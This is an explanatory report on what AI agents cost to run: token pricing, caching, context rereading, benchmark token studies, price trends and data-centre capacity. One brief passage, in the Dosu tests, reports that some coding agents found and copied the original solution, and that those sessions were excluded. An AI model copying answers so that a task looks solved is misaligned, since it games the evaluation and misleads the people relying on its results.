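# What AI agents cost to run, what they return, and whether data centres can keep up

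## Tokens, agents and who pays for them

An AI agent is software in which a language model works on a task over many rounds, with little help from a person. In each round the model can call a tool, such as a file reader or a web search, and read the result. Companies use agents to write software, research questions and process documents. Every round costs money, because whoever runs the model charges for the text that goes in and comes out. Every round also uses chip time in a data centre, and new data centres can take years to build.

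This raises the questions of whether an agent's work is worth what the agent costs to run, and whether the world's chips, buildings and power supplies can serve all the agents people want to run. The token is the unit common to both questions.

### Tokens, and why writing costs more than reading

Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, receives "strawberry" as "str", "aw" and "berry", according to *Tokenization*, an explainer on the personal website leerob.com. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts a token of ordinary English at about four characters, or three quarters of a word, and lists the US Declaration of Independence at 1,695 tokens. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, puts an average web page at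 about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000.

Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text than its predecessor did. Reading the same file can therefore cost different amounts on two models with the same price per token.

Developers spend computing power on models in two main ways, training and inference. In training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and practice problems through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, known as weights, until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model to produce output for somebody. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, counts both uses, along with research, in its figures for the leading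 developers' computing. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it, while the cost of inference rises with every request. A company running an agent pays mostly for inference.

Providers price that inference separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. In mid-November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model. Claude Opus 5.5 cost half as much, at $4 and $20. These prices are for the application programming interface (API), through which a customer's own software sends requests directly to the model. Output costs five times as much as input for both models, and *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) gives a range of three to eight times across the main commercial providers.

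The gap exists because a model can process all of its input tokens in parallel but has to produce output tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory again for every new output token, which leaves their arithmetic units partly idle in the meantime.

In *The Cost of Context*, Ruf and Detyniecki (2026) ran two small open models on an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. With efficient serving software, one output token took 750 to 850 times as much electricity as one input token. No provider's prices for the two differ by nearly that much. They processed one request at a time, whereas a commercial service processes many together, so each read from memory helps generate a token for every request.

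Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for these reasoning tokens as output, even if the user never sees them.

### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

An agent works in a loop, whereas a simple chatbot replies to a question and waits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool. After a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model.

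Bolin's example is a request to add an architecture diagram to a README, the file that introduces a software project. He shows only the opening tool call and the closing message. A plausible run from one to the other would take five rounds:

1. The harness sends standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note of the working folder and the user's request. The model asks to see the README, and the harness fetches it.
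2. The harness sends all of that again, with the README's text added. The model asks for a list of the project's folders.
3. The list goes in as well. The model asks to open two files that show how the parts of the program connect.
4. Having read those files, the model writes the diagram and asks the harness to insert it into the README.
5. The harness reports that the edit worked. The model asks for no more tools and writes a short message to say that it has added the diagram.

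The user types one sentence, and the model runs five times. In Bolin's example, the user then complains that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the entire history included in the input.

Everything the model reads in one round is its context. Codex treats every request as self-contained, so it sends the full context each time, and the context grows from round to round. Providers give a large discount on cached input, the part they have already processed and stored. Cached input for Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens instead of $8. The context window limits how long the context can get, and for most of Anthropic's current models it is a million tokens. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one message, enough to fill the window, and that Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it gets too long.

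Because agents reread so much, their requests tend to have more input than output. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses a year of requests to a range of models and finds that most follow this pattern. It is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5, which receives long inputs and returns short answers. The study interprets this as a sign of coding and agent work, but that is an inference from token counts.

In Anthropic's pricing example, a one-hour coding session with Opus 5.5 that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens costs $0.58, made up of $0.20 for input, $0.30 for output and $0.08 for hosting the session. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to about $0.43. This is a vendor's example, and a modest one, since a single research paper would use more than twice as many input tokens. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in the company's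 own tests the model worked for days and coordinated more than a thousand subagents, each of which takes on part of a job and reads and writes its own tokens.

### Where the money goes

The company that uses an agent pays a tool vendor, which supplies the harness and the user interface. The vendor pays a model developer for tokens. The vendor and the developer are often the same firm. For example, OpenAI sells Codex and Anthropic sells the coding agent Claude Code.

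Customers pay in roughly three ways. A flat subscription lets one person use the product for a fixed monthly fee, up to a limit. A seat licence does the same for an organisation, which pays a fixed fee for each employee. Under metered pricing, the customer pays for the tokens it uses, so the bill has no ceiling unless somebody sets one.

Real plans combine flat fees and metered pricing. *Claude Fable 5 Price* (2026), a third-party guide from Claude Fast, reports that when Anthropic settled its terms for Fable 5, an earlier model, in July 2026, the more expensive Max subscription included the model for up to half of the weekly usage limit. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan had to buy credits at API rates. A flat fee puts the risk of heavy use, such as an agent left running overnight, on the vendor, while metered pricing puts it on the customer.

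The model developer's largest supplier is usually a cloud company, which owns or leases data centres and rents out the computers inside. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among the companies Anthropic rents from. These contracts are long. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing showed $518 billion of computing commitments that the company largely cannot cancel. A month later, the headline of Tully (2026), *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, described a thriving business with a $441 billion "asterisk". On either figure, the developer has promised its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, while many of its customers pay as they go and can cut back next month.

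Cloud companies also sell AI models and invest in their developers. A business can buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud and get the invoice from that company. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic books the full amount of such a sale as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a marketing cost, which matters when comparing its revenue with another developer's. In April 2026, Amazon committed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic's equity, and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to *Meet the Father of Claude*, a note from the investment firm InterCapital. Some of the money Amazon invests therefore returns to it as cloud spending.

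The companies that make the equipment are at the far end of the payment chain. Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to outside customers, while Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and pays partners such as Broadcom to supply them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Servers, networking and the building add substantially to the cost of the chips, and the site also needs transformers, switchgear, cooling and often generators. The data-centre owner has to pay for much of this before the site can serve any tokens. In discussing Anthropic's contracts, Morningstar distinguishes capacity that a developer has signed for from capacity that has its permits and power and is running.

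### Watts and H100-equivalents

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. A watt is a rate of energy use. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt a million and a gigawatt a billion. Watt-hours measure the total energy used over time. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, or 8.8 trillion watt-hours.

The A100 chips that Ruf and Detyniecki tested levelled off at around 300 watts under heavy load. Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. On those numbers, a one-gigawatt site could run about 1.7 million A100s. It could run fewer of the newest chips, which each draw more power but do far more work.

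AI chips differ so much that counting them is a poor way to measure computing power. Epoch AI therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. It divides the maximum number of operations per second a chip can perform, in a number format common in AI work, by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, which need over 10 gigawatts of power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* compares this to twice the consumption of New York City.

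The unit is only a rough guide to how many agents a set of chips can serve. It is based on the chips' specified performance, which real workloads seldom reach. It also counts arithmetic, but how fast a model generates output depends heavily on memory.

### From chat to agents

Companies were less concerned about the cost of AI and the load on chips when most people used it to ask a question and read an answer. Agents changed that during 2025 and 2026. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) links the rise of agents to a surge in token use. It cites OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, where weekly volume rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, nearly 68-fold in 15 months. Some of that rise presumably came from OpenRouter winning customers, so the figure exaggerates the growth of the whole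 market, but the rise is so large that the market probably still grew substantially.

By the spring of 2026 finance departments had noticed the cost of AI. Axios' *AI sticker shock hits corporate America*, published in late May, relayed a report that Microsoft had cancelled most of its Claude Code licences, partly because of cost, and quoted Uber's chief operating officer calling AI costs "harder to justify". A consultant told Axios that a client had set no usage limits on its employees' Claude licences and spent half a billion dollars in one month. That story is anonymous and second-hand, but complaints about cost were common enough that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far", as Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported a few days later.

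In the same weeks, Epoch AI estimated in an article on a compute crunch that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was more than tripling each year, while demand, as far as anyone could measure it, was growing about tenfold. Epoch AI called its figures highly uncertain, but judged that if the trends held, a shortage was likely near, especially for the long-context work that agents do.

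## Where an agent's tokens go

Most of an agent's bill is for input tokens, and most of that input is text the model has already processed. For example, a file the agent opens early counts as input again in every later round of the session.

### How the input adds up

Suppose that the context starts at c tokens and that each round adds d more, made up of the model's own message and the result of the tool it called. The model reads c tokens in round 1, c + d in round 2, c + 2d in round 3, and c + (n − 1)d in round n. Adding up all n rounds gives:

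total input = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The nc part grows linearly with the number of rounds, while the other part grows roughly quadratically and is much larger in a long session.

If an agent starts with a context of 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 per round, the model reads 2.95 million input tokens over 50 rounds. Rereading the starting context every round accounts for 500,000 of them, and the accumulated history accounts for the other 2.45 million. The last round contains everything that has entered the session so far, which is 108,000 tokens. The model reads each of those for the first time only once, so the other 96% of the total is rereading. If the job takes 100 rounds, the total rises to 10.9 million, or 3.7 times as much.

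These assumptions are modest. According to Anthropic's price list, describing its browser tools to the model takes about 6,600 tokens before the user types anything. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) covers 28 days of one developer's logged work with Claude Code at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Its counts work out to about 3,400 new tokens per request, on top of a context that averaged about 480,000.

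Real sessions grow unevenly, and the harness shortens the history when it gets too long. Until then, the total follows the formula fairly well.

### What caching does to the bill

Long sessions would be very expensive at full price. The discount on cached input lowers the cost, although the chips still have to fetch the stored results from memory. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store new text for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs 5% of the input price on Claude Opus 5.5, 2.5% on Fable 5.2 and 10% on most of the company's other models. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, has a similar structure, with storage for 30 minutes or 12 hours.

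The table prices the 50-round session on Opus 5.5, using five-minute storage and assuming that the model writes 400 tokens per round.

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $0.43 | $0.54 |
| Reread input | 2,842,000 | $11.37 | $0.57 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Total | 2,970,000 | $12.20 | $1.51 |

Caching cuts the bill by 88%, close to the 88.6% that Peng and colleagues calculated for their developer, who used the older Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with 30-minute storage, every price is double, so the session costs $24.40 without caching and $3.02 with it.

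Even with caching, input makes up almost three quarters of the bill. The discount doesn't change how the cost grows as rounds are added. A 100-round session costs $3.98, and rereading accounts for more than half of that. Storing a token on Opus 5.5 costs 25 times as much as reading it back once, so rereading becomes the larger input cost when the average token has been reread more than 25 times, as in the 50-round session, where the average is 26.

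The discount lasts only as long as the stored copy. If the user goes to lunch after round 50 and the copy expires, the provider has to process and store all 108,000 tokens again. That raises the cost from about $0.02 to $0.54, which is nearly as much as all the earlier rereading in the session cost.

### Sixteen thousand runs on 500 problems

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the tokens that eight models used on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Each model tried every issue four times, for 16,000 runs in total. The harness, an open-source program called OpenHands, carried the full history forward unchanged, as the formula assumes.

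On average, these tasks took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem that a model answers in a single response. Most of the extra tokens were input. Bai and colleagues call the growth of input exponential, but if each round adds a similar amount to the context, total input grows with the square of the number of rounds, which is slower than exponential growth. The three kinds of task also came from different datasets. Repairing a bug in a large project takes more work than answering a question about a piece of code, so the ratios partly reflect the size of the tasks.

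For Sonnet 4.5, they also divided each run into phases:

| Phase | What the agent does | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Plans the work and reproduces the problem | 10% |
| Explore | Searches the code and looks for the cause | 30% |
| Fix | Edits and debugs | 34% |
| Validate | Runs tests | 17% |
| Closeout | Cleans up and writes a summary | 10% |

Cached input was the largest item in every phase, both in tokens and in dollars. Bai and colleagues put the price of an output token at about 80 times that of a cached input token, though Anthropic's list prices for Sonnet models of that generation give a ratio of 50. Cached input still cost more in total because the agents reread so much text.

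In one run they followed, on an issue in the astronomy library Astropy, the cost of rereading rose slowly and steadily from round to round. Anything new entering the context added a sharp peak. In round 1 the model planned its approach, so output was the main cost. In round 10 it opened a test file, and in rounds 23 and 28 it ran tests, which brought in a lot of new input. Output dominated again in round 17, when the model wrote a test script, and in round 31, when it summed up its fix.

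### Why a longer run is seldom a better one

Averaged over models and runs, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. Even when the same model tried the same problem four times, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

The extra tokens did little to improve accuracy. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell in the runs that used the most. In the expensive runs, the agents went back to view and edit the same files much more often, and each repeat lengthened the context for every later round.

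The ranking shows that a high token count is poor evidence of careful work. It doesn't prove that a spending cap would improve results. An agent that misunderstands a bug will keep searching, so the run may be long because it is going badly.

All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and none solved another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 they failed than on the 230 they solved, perhaps because they are bad at detecting when to stop. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 used less than half a million extra tokens per failed problem, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra.

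Token use depended partly on the model. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models' ranking by token use was much the same on the problems they all solved as on those they all failed. Kimi-K2 had both the highest cost and the lowest accuracy. Where token use was higher, about half of all file views and edits were of files the agent had already viewed or edited.

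The harness also affects cost. The case study *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the cost of a finished feature varied by a factor of about 2.5 between harnesses running the same model.

### Can anyone predict the cost?

Human estimates of a task's difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use on it. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long a professional developer would need for each problem. The rank correlation between those estimates and actual token use (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship) was 0.32. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and 11% of those rated at over an hour took fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

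The models were not much better at forecasting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each model look through the code and run the existing tests, then asked it to estimate how many tokens a fix would take, collecting three forecasts per problem. The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in those tokens. The best for input tokens was 0.38, for Kimi-K2.

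All eight models also underestimated token use, especially for input, where their forecasts stayed in a narrow range while actual use reached millions of tokens. The prompt included a worked example with its own token estimate, which might have anchored the forecasts. To check, the researchers removed the example and retested Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that still followed the instructions reliably without it. The underestimates got worse, and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

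Forecasting also uses tokens. GPT-5.2's forecast cost less than 6% as much as the task, and Sonnet 4.5's cost about a third as much. The forecasts by Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task.

A cheap forecast could still help flag jobs that are likely to be expensive, as Bai and colleagues suggest, but it can't reliably predict the price of a single job. Even a company that had already run the identical problem several times would face a wide range of possible costs, because a model's runs on the same problem differ about twofold.

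### Do newer models behave the same way?

The models in that experiment all date from 2025. Measurements of later models come mostly from individual users' logs, which cover real work but lack repeated trials. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a billion tokens from ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code sessions in the summer of 2026. Cached input made up 94.8% of the tokens and output less than 0.4%. A usage panel that the software developer Simon Willison posted on his blog shows 57.6 million tokens of cached input and 0.3 million of output, with an estimated saving of $517 from caching.

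*Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* (2026) covers the most recent models. Its agents, running on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, searched for better formulas for a type of quantum-mechanical calculation used in chemistry. The GPT-6 Astra agent used about two and a half times as many tokens per candidate formula as the Opus 5.5 agent, excluding one unusually large charge to the Opus 5.5 agent. The GPT-6 Astra agent wrote less, so the extra tokens came from what it read.

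*Your coding agent budget pays for context, not code* (Dolezal, 2026) reports tests by Dosu, a company that sells a product that gives coding agents context. Dosu had Claude Code and Codex redo 60 changes from a public software project. It excluded 8 sessions in which the agent had found and copied the original solution, leaving 112.

| Source | Model | Cached share of all tokens | Tokens read per token written |
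|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 99.2% | 760 |
| Vartziotis and colleagues | Seven Claude models | 94.8% | 273 |
| Willison | Claude | 98.1% | 194 |
| *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* | Opus 5.5 | 97.4% | 159 |
| *Agent-Guided Discovery of Exchange-Correlation Functionals with Physics-based Validation* | GPT-6 Astra | 98.3% | 506 |
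| Dolezal (vendor) | Opus 4.8 | not given | 198 |
| Dolezal (vendor) | GPT-5.5 | not given | 134 |

Dosu found that 46% of the money went on work before the agent made its first edit, and 26% on writing code, including builds and tests. Dosu sells context, so this result suits its business, but it fits reasonably well with Bai and colleagues' finding that setup and exploration took 40% of the rounds. Dosu gives the example of two changes of about 60 lines each. A self-contained change cost $0.74 with Claude Code, while one that required the agent to understand much more of the project cost $5.43.

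Bai and colleagues' conclusion that cached input was the largest cost in dollars in their tests needs updating. Cached input cost 10% of the normal input price on the model they analysed, but the discount has since grown on some models. For example, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% cut in the price of cached input with Fable 5.1.

The token counts from Vartziotis and colleagues show what difference this makes. If all the engineer's work had been charged at Opus 4.8 prices with five-minute storage, cached input would have made up 54% of the bill, newly stored input 35% and output 10%. At Opus 5.5 prices, the cached share would have fallen to 37%, and newly stored input would have become the largest item, at 48%. Total input would still have made up 86%.

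For the developer at Pegatron, however, rereading would still make up about three quarters of the bill at Opus 5.5 prices. The average token in the developer's log was reread about 140 times, compared with 19 in the engineer's. Someone who works like the developer would save the most by keeping sessions shorter, while the engineer might save more by having the agent open fewer files.

### Shortening the context

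Much of what an agent rereads comes from earlier tasks. In the sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues studied, the cached input per round grew 5.3-fold, from about 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a session to 372,000 in the last. Within a single task, it grew only 1.4-fold. Nearly half of the engineer's requests involved no tool call, but even a question about existing code typically used many tokens because the model reread everything that had come before.

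Starting a new session for every task would have cut cached input by an estimated 76%. This is an upper limit, because an agent in a new session may have to relearn what it knew in the previous one.

The saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens. Splitting the 50-round example into five sessions of ten rounds, each with its own starting context, cuts total input by 68%, from 2.95 million tokens to 950,000. The cost of that input on Opus 5.5 falls by only 22%, from $1.11 to $0.86, because most of the tokens saved were cheap ones. If each of the four later sessions had to start by reopening about 9,000 tokens from the earlier work, the saving in money would disappear.

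Some harnesses instead compress the history during a session, by deleting old tool results or replacing them with a summary. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of these methods, distinguishes the largest context in any one round from the total over the whole run. A rule that compresses the history at a certain length limits the largest context but not the total, since the agent can run for more rounds. Writing a summary also takes an extra call to a model. Deleting an old message makes the stored copy unusable from that point on, so the study counts everything after it as fresh input.

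Compression can even raise costs. In an experiment described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent used extra rounds to work out what was missing and read it again. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) therefore measures cost per successful run, which includes the money spent on failures. It also attributes many inflated claims of savings to confusion between the text a tool produces, the part of it that reaches the model and the text the model writes.

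### What subagents add

Under the formula, handing work to subagents may save tokens because each subagent has its own context. If five subagents each work for ten rounds, they read 950,000 tokens in total, the same as the five short sessions above.

Subagents also add tokens, because the main agent has to write instructions and read their reports, and several subagents may open the same files. He et al. call the text that agents exchange communication tokens, and compare it to the cost of coordinating people within a company. The number of these tokens depends on how often the agents have to consult each other.

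In the engineer's log, Vartziotis and colleagues found 123 subtasks that the main agent had passed to subagents. They recovered full records for the 106 that ran while the main agent waited. These averaged about 13 model calls and 560,000 tokens each. A subagent call used about 45,000 tokens, compared with 267,000 for a call in the main session. Most of the subagent calls also ran on Haiku 4.5, a much cheaper model, but the log doesn't show what the same subtasks would have cost in the main session.

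Subagents can also multiply the work that runs at once, and Anthropic has tested Fable 5.2 with more than a thousand of them. A thousand subtasks of the size in the engineer's log would use about 560 million tokens, more than half of what the main sessions used in ten weeks.

Tokens used by subagents are easy to overlook. For each finished subtask, the main session's log recorded only the subagent's last call, so it showed 6 million tokens when the subagents had used 60 million. Nothing in the log indicated that the rest were missing. If the provider bills for every call, as it presumably does, a company that counts tokens from these logs will be charged for more than it counted.

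## Why bills rise while the price of a token falls

People may mean any of three things by the price of AI. The price of a fixed level of performance, such as a given score on an exam, has dropped enormously. The price of the newest model has not, and nobody has shown clearly what is happening to the price of a finished task. A company's bill also depends on the number of tokens it uses, which can grow faster than any of these prices falls.

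### The same performance for less

In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, which compounds to about a 13-fold fall in a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. At the end of January 2025, scoring 75% cost about 30 cents per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a roughly 725-fold drop.

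The cost of a given level of performance fell by 50–52% per quarter in maths but only 39–43% in games. It fell by 66% per quarter when that level was new and by 32% per quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until rivals catch up.

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found much more variation, with prices falling between 9-fold and 900-fold per year depending on the task and level of performance. Matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The analysis covered April 2023 to March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). It compared prices per token, so it did not count the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning.

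Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) counted those tokens in *The Price of Progress* and found that the price fell more slowly, by five- to tenfold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition. Of their three benchmarks, the coding test SWE-bench Verified is the closest to what agents do. Their central estimate on that test was a 4.7-fold fall per year, but with only 13 data points they could not rule out that the price had stayed the same or risen.

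Some of the fall in token prices may be a subsidy. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have let AI companies sell at a loss.

### What the newest model costs

A company that always buys the best model benefits little from this fall in the price per token. The table shows list prices per million tokens, assuming three input tokens for every output token. The older prices are from Epoch AI's data, and the 2026 prices are from the developers' price lists.

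| Model | Date of price | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | November 2021 | $60.00 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $30.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Late 2026 | $8.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Late 2026 | $16.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Late 2026 | $16.00 |

The price per token of leading models fell sharply until the middle of 2024. Today's leading models cost more per token than GPT-4o did, though they can also do far more. These prices assume three input tokens for every output token. Agents read much more than that for each token they write, but the ratio allows a comparison with older models.

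In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied 21,024 list prices and found that developers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale. Existing models became only about 7% cheaper per year between January 2025 and July 2026, and new models tended to launch at prices close to those of the models they surpassed. After adjusting for capability, Zhu estimates that the price per token fell by about 40% per year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). The whole decline came from new models being more capable.

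The adjusted price also fell in steps. Half of the decline occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

A 40% fall is much smaller than Roodman's 92% (13-fold) fall. Zhu measured list prices per token across the whole market, while Roodman measured the cost per question of the cheapest model and settings that were good enough. A buyer who switches every few months to the cheapest adequate model may see costs fall at about Roodman's rate. A buyer who stays with one model gets the 7% fall Zhu found, and one who always upgrades gets a better model for a similar price per token.

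The best models also tend to use more tokens. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold per year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The range is rough because only five to seven models per benchmark held the record. In their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly higher score takes 100 times as much of it, so reaching the new score costs 10 times as much as reaching the old one did.

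In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI argued that this higher cost may not last, because the cost of any given capability falls quickly. That helps a company that is happy with last year's best performance, but one that keeps moving to the newest model pays the higher cost each time.

### What a finished task costs

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task by multiplying each model's list price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Two versions of this index rose and one fell, but all three were too uncertain to tell a rise from a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from the paper's first version.

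CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a company blog post from August 2026, is more definite. It uses measured costs per task to estimate that a given level of capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Like Roodman's figure, this estimate holds capability fixed, so it applies to a company that keeps giving AI the same work and looks for the cheapest model that can do it.

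The cost of finishing a task often includes failed attempts and a person's time to check the result. Suppose an agent uses $5 of tokens on a task and an employee spends $20 worth of time reviewing the work. If tokens become 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $25 to about $20.40, a saving of only 18%.

### The arithmetic of a bill

Spending on tokens is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price per token. If the price falls by a factor of a and the number of tokens rises by a factor of b, spending changes by a factor of b/a. For example, if the price falls to a fifth of what it was and the number of tokens grows twentyfold, the bill is 20/5 = 4 times as large.

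The number of tokens a company uses is the number of tasks multiplied by the tokens per task. If it gives agents twice as many tasks and each task takes ten times as many tokens, it uses twenty times as many tokens. Longer jobs alone can cancel out a large price cut. The 50-round session priced earlier cost $1.51 on Opus 5.5 with caching, and a 100-round session cost $3.98. A company whose jobs doubled in length like this would need a 62% price cut to keep its cost per job the same.

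The average price a company pays per token depends on which models it uses, as well as on list prices. American businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and $0.68 in September, a fall of 41%, according to data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026). Both figures are far below the list prices of leading models, presumably because most of the tokens were cached input. The 50-round session on Opus 5.5 works out at $0.51 per million tokens.

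Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, attributes the 41% fall in the average price of a token partly to price cuts and partly to customers choosing cheaper models. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, for example, and the most advanced models' share of use dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September. After a fall of that size, a company's bill rises only if it uses more than about 69% more tokens.

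### Do lower prices cause the extra use?

When something becomes cheaper to use, people often use more of it, which offsets some of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows so much that total consumption rises, they call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The equivalent for an AI bill is a price cut that causes b to exceed a.

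Sellers of AI expect use to grow as prices fall. In an essay quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman wrote that "lower prices lead to much more use". Altman also wrote that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but Epoch AI's price data show a five- to ninefold fall, depending on the version of GPT-4o.

Bills can rise without the paradox, because token use can also grow when models become able to do new kinds of work, more employees get access, or a new harness sends more text. Better evidence for the paradox would be that, after a price cut on an unchanged model, customers who got the lower price increased their use more than similar customers who didn't. Total spending would also have to rise. After an 80% cut, spending on that model grows only if token use rises more than fivefold, but some of those tokens may come from customers who switched from other models.

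Ramp's data show that the top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026. Between the start of August and early September, the average price per token fell by 22% for Anthropic's models and 38% for OpenAI's. If the prices these top spenders paid fell by similar amounts, their token use per employee must have risen by roughly 15% to 45%.

That would be consistent with a rebound in which b is smaller than a, so the bill still fell. But this covers only one month, when companies were steering employees towards cheaper models. The result could be different over a longer period, especially if companies take time to find new uses for cheap tokens.

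### A hundred agents for a month

One of the largest public bills for agents belongs to Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Steinberger's team of three ran about 100 instances of Codex at once on the project. In 30 days, the instances made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, mostly with GPT-5.5. The bill was $1,305,088.81 at API prices.

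The agents used 603 billion tokens at a cost of about $1.3 million, or $2.16 per million tokens. Much of that was a premium for Codex's Fast Mode. Steinberger estimated that the same work would have cost about $300,000 without it.

| | With Fast Mode | Without Fast Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Total for 30 days | $1,305,000 | about $300,000 |
| Per million tokens | $2.16 | $0.50 |
| Per request | $0.17 | $0.04 |
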